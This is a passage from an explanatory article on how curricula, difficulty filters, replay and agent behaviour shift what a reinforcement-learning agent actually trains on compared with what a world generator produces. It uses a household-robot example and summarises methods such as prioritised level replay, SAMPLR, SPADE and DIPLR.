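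| First | 0.30 | 40% | 0 |
| Second | 0.31 | 22% | 0 |
| Third | 0.32 | 9% | 0 |

The novelty score rises slightly while the robot loses most of its practice with clutter and never encounters a fire. Hughes and colleagues state the general point themselves: "Novelty and learnability give no guarantee of coverage." They cite programs modelled on AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself. The programs played at a very high level, yet other researchers found simple ways to beat them that amateurs could learn. For generated worlds, the auditor can catch such gaps by drawing a random sample from every batch, instead of its most novel worlds, and counting how often each situation on the designer's list appears.

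## Does the agent train on the same worlds that the audit sampled?

A random sample from every batch shows what a generator produced, but the agent may train on a very different mix. In the invented audit, 6.2% of kitchens had a pet, but kitchens with pets could easily make up only about 0.5% of a household robot's training.

### From the generator to the learner

The mix can change at five points:

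- *Prompts.* A curriculum, which decides what the agent practises next, may request some prompts more often as the agent improves.
- *Filters.* A judge may remove broken worlds, or worlds that are too easy or too hard.
- *Replay.* The system may store some worlds and use them many times.
- *Early endings.* An episode stops when the agent succeeds, fails or runs out of time, so the agent never sees what would have come later.
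- *The agent's route.* A robot that never opens the pantry learns nothing about pantries.

Suppose a difficulty filter keeps 20% of the kitchens with a pet, because a cat underfoot makes most tasks too hard, and 60% of the others. Episodes with a pet last 100 steps on average, because many end when the robot bumps into the animal. The other episodes last 400. For every 1,000 generated kitchens, this gives:

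| Stage | With a pet | Without a pet | Share with a pet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchens generated | 62 | 938 | 6.2% |
| Kitchens kept | 12.4 | 562.8 | 2.2% |
| Training steps | 1,240 | 225,120 | 0.5% |

If the pet is in view for a quarter of those 1,240 steps, the robot sees a pet in only 0.14% of its training.

The share that matters is 2.2% if the training method weights every episode equally and 0.5% if it weights every step equally. Using each pet kitchen 12 times as often would bring the share of steps back to 6.2%, but the robot would keep training in the same dozen kitchens. Generating more kitchens with pets would give it more variety.

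### The occupancy measure

The *occupancy measure* is the share of time an agent spends in each state taking each action. If a kitchen robot spends 30 of its 100 steps standing at the sink and reaching for the tap, that state and action together have an occupancy of 0.3.

Write ρ(s, a | w) for the occupancy of state s and action a in world w. Let k(w) be the average number of times the system trains on w each time the generator produces it. This is 0 if a filter always rejects the world, and it can exceed 1 with replay. Let L(w) be the average length of an episode there. If every step has equal weight, the experience distribution is

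E(s, a) = Σ_w P(w) · k(w) · L(w) · ρ(s, a | w) / Σ_w P(w) · k(w) · L(w)

For the pet kitchens, P · k · L is 0.062 × 0.2 × 100 = 1.24 steps per generated kitchen, and for the others it is 0.938 × 0.6 × 400 = 225.12.

Sampling the generator estimates only P. The other three quantities depend on the agent, so the experience distribution can shift during training even if the model and the prompts stay fixed.

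### Curricula that change the mix on purpose

In *unsupervised environment design*, a program called the teacher picks training worlds to suit the agent's current ability. Many teachers choose worlds by regret, the gap between the best possible score and the agent's own (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Fixed Tasks*). Regret is zero in a world the agent has mastered, and also in an impossible world, where even the best agent would fail. The best possible score is usually unknown, so one common method substitutes the highest score the agent has achieved in that world so far.

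*Prioritised level replay* keeps a store of high-regret worlds. In each episode, the agent trains on either a stored world or a new one from the generator. The *robust* version trains the agent only on stored worlds and uses new ones only to estimate regret. ACCEL also edits stored worlds, for example by moving an object.

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues measured how far such a teacher can shift the mix. Their agent received a random task, such as going to a ball and then to a red square, in a random set of rooms. Only 2.7% of these combinations were solvable, since a task might involve a red door in a world without doors. Late in training, nearly 100% of the combinations stored for replay were solvable. The shift helped, since an agent trained on random combinations solved almost nothing. When tasks involved only objects present in the rooms, 83.4% of combinations were solvable and random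 training worked about as well as replay.

In one version of the experiment, the generator made only single rooms with one object and a one-step task, and all further complexity came from edits. An auditor who sampled that generator would have found none of the harder worlds the agent later trained on. Those worlds have P(w) = 0, so the formula above can't describe them unless P includes edited worlds.

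Furelos-Blanco and colleagues list several weaknesses of regret. The worlds with the highest regret may be nearly identical. Training can stall because some regret may be impossible to remove. The usual estimates of regret also correlate more closely with the agent's success rate than with its true regret, so a designer can't use the definition of regret to predict which worlds the teacher will favour.

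### When the shift misleads the agent

*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) calls this change in the mix of worlds *curriculum-induced covariate shift*. The shift does not change the best action if the agent can observe everything relevant and the curriculum still includes every situation. If something relevant is hidden, the agent has to act on how likely each possibility is, and it may learn the wrong probabilities from the curriculum.

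In one of their tests, an agent crosses several rooms and then eats an apple or a banana without knowing which is correct. A correct apple earns 3 points and a correct banana earns 10. The apple is correct in 70% of worlds, so always choosing it earns 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 points on average, while always choosing the banana earns 0.3 × 10 = 3. If a curriculum made the apple correct in 80% of training worlds, the averages would be 2.4 and 2, and the agent would learn to choose the apple even though the banana earns more in the original distribution.

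A second test used a racing game with invisible black ice, which covered about 6% of the track on average. A curriculum that seeks out difficulty might be expected to show the driver more ice. In fact, robust replay showed it less ice than random sampling did. Jiang and colleagues suggest that drivers can score higher on ice-free tracks, which leaves more room for regret. Here are the average scores on unfamiliar tracks:

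| Training method | Usual amount of ice | Ice on 40% of the track |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 581 | 95 |
| Robust replay | 543 | 43 |
| Robust replay with ice at its true rate | 618 | 75 |
| SAMPLR | 616 | 195 |

SAMPLR, the researchers' own method, lets the teacher favour icy tracks but computes each action's result as if the ice had been redrawn at its true odds, given what the driver has experienced so far. With the usual amount of ice, the gap between robust replay and random sampling could be due to chance, since each figure averages only ten runs, but the gap between robust replay and SAMPLR is much harder to attribute to chance.

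SAMPLR requires the true odds and a simulator that can return to an exact state. A world written in code can often do this, but Genie 3 doesn't let users reset it this way.

The household robot can see a cat on the floor but not one behind a closed door, so how hard it should push the door depends on how common cats are. If cats are much rarer in training than in real homes, the robot may learn to push too hard.

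### SPADE: a generator that learns too

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) trained a language model both to design environments and to solve them. As designer, the model writes a game or a set of simulated tools as a Python program, plus a hint that makes the task easier without giving the answer. As agent, it attempts the task with and without the hint. The difference between the two average scores is an estimate of regret. In one example, the average was 0.65 with the hint and 0.30 without it, a difference of 0.35.

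This estimate makes up 40% of the designer's reward. The other 60% depends on the agent's win rate and is highest when the agent wins 40% to 60% of the time.

Both roles share the same weights, so every training update changes the generator as well as the agent. An audit before training would describe a generator that soon no longer exists. The researchers instead analysed all 3,310 environments from their main run:

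| Measure | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Environments where the agent wins 20% to 80% of the time | 16% | 31% |
| Physics environments whose opening text states the formula | 25% | 5% |
| Different reward levels per environment | 3.7 | 5.8 |
| Vendi score of a batch of 24 | 20.8 | 21.0 |

The first row reflects the agent's progress as well as the designer's. The second and third rows describe the programs themselves, which clearly changed, but the range of subjects stayed almost the same. A simple classifier given one early and one late environment would order them correctly only about 55% of the time. An early audit would therefore have stayed accurate about subjects but not about difficulty.

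Liu and colleagues attribute the stable variety to seeding each environment with documents from a collection of 15,000 texts on mathematics and science. In a run without those documents, variety collapsed, and the designer once produced the same rotating maze 41 times in a row.

### Choosing worlds by what the agent does in them

*Generalization through Diversity* (Li, Varakantham and Li, 2023) argues that comparing the settings of two worlds leaves out what the agent does in them. Its method, DIPLR, runs the current agent in each world and compares the resulting occupancy measures.

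The comparison uses the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance that the recorded points in one sample must move to match the other. Suppose a robot spends 80% of its time at the sink and 20% at the door in one kitchen, and 30% at the sink and 70% at the door in another. If the sink and door are 4 metres apart and only position counts, half of the recorded points must move 4 metres, so the Wasserstein distance is 2 metres.

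DIPLR favours worlds that have high regret and are far from their nearest neighbour in the store. In maze tests, it beat robust replay by more than 20% on a summary score. A version that ignored regret did at least as well as robust replay in the mazes and better in five of six tests with a simulated walker. *Generalization through Diversity* also reports good results on racing tracks, but it did not include worlds generated as video.

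An auditor could use the same distance to check how closely the audit's rollouts match those from the agent's training. CENIE's novelty score, from the previous section, could help find the unfamiliar parts. Neither measure can detect differences behind doors that the robot never opens.

### Worlds that only a skilled agent reaches

In a generated video world, the generator produces no frames of the room behind a door until someone opens the door. The agent's skill therefore affects what the generator produces, as well as which parts of the world the agent sees.

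Suppose one pantry in 50 contains a fire. The audit's script tries the nearest door, which leads to a pantry in 2% of kitchens. The trained robot fetches food, so it opens the pantry in 90% of kitchens. The script finds a fire in 0.04% of kitchens and the robot in 1.8%. An audit of 1,000 kitchens has a 67% chance of finding no fire, which would give an upper limit of 0.3% on the fire rate. That limit is correct for the script, but the robot's true rate is six times the limit.

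A skilled agent can also see less of a world than a script does. A robot that walks straight to the kettle may finish before it has seen half of the room. An auditor should therefore explore with both the script and copies of the agent saved at several stages of training. Before the first training run, the auditor could use an agent from an earlier project instead of those copies. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of what scripts and agents see in Genie worlds.

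### Sampling the training log

The auditor can avoid modelling each of these stages by sampling the record of what the agent trained on. To estimate a share of training steps, the auditor must give every step the same chance of selection. Picking episodes uniformly at random and taking one step from each would instead estimate the share of episodes, which is 2.2% for the pets rather than 0.5%. Choosing episodes with probability proportional to their length corrects this. As with prompts and seeds, one step from each of many episodes is more informative than many steps from a few. Estimating the 0.5% share with a typical error of a fifth of its value takes about 4,600 steps.

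By the time the designer audits the logs, the agent has already learned from the data. The designer can limit the damage by checking the first few per cent of the run and repeating the check regularly. Regular checks also reveal changes that don't show in the average for the whole run. For example, pet kitchens might supply 1.2% of steps in the first third of a run, 0.3% in the second and 0.05% in the last, for an average of about 0.5%.

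The log also covers only one run. Chance events early in training affect which worlds a replay system stores, so another run with the same generator and settings could produce a different mix. Logs from several runs would show how much the figures vary.

Logs may also omit important details. SPADE's public log doesn't include the reward for each environment, so outsiders can't tell from it which ones the agent found learnable. The system also deletes each set of training environments when it makes the next, so a developer who wants to re-examine them has to save copies. SPADE keeps rejected candidates, which lets an auditor distinguish a generator that rarely makes something from a filter that removes it. In the pet example, such records would show that the filter removed 80% of the pet kitchens and that the remaining episodes ended early. The designer could then relax the filter, or let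 an episode continue after the robot bumps into the cat.
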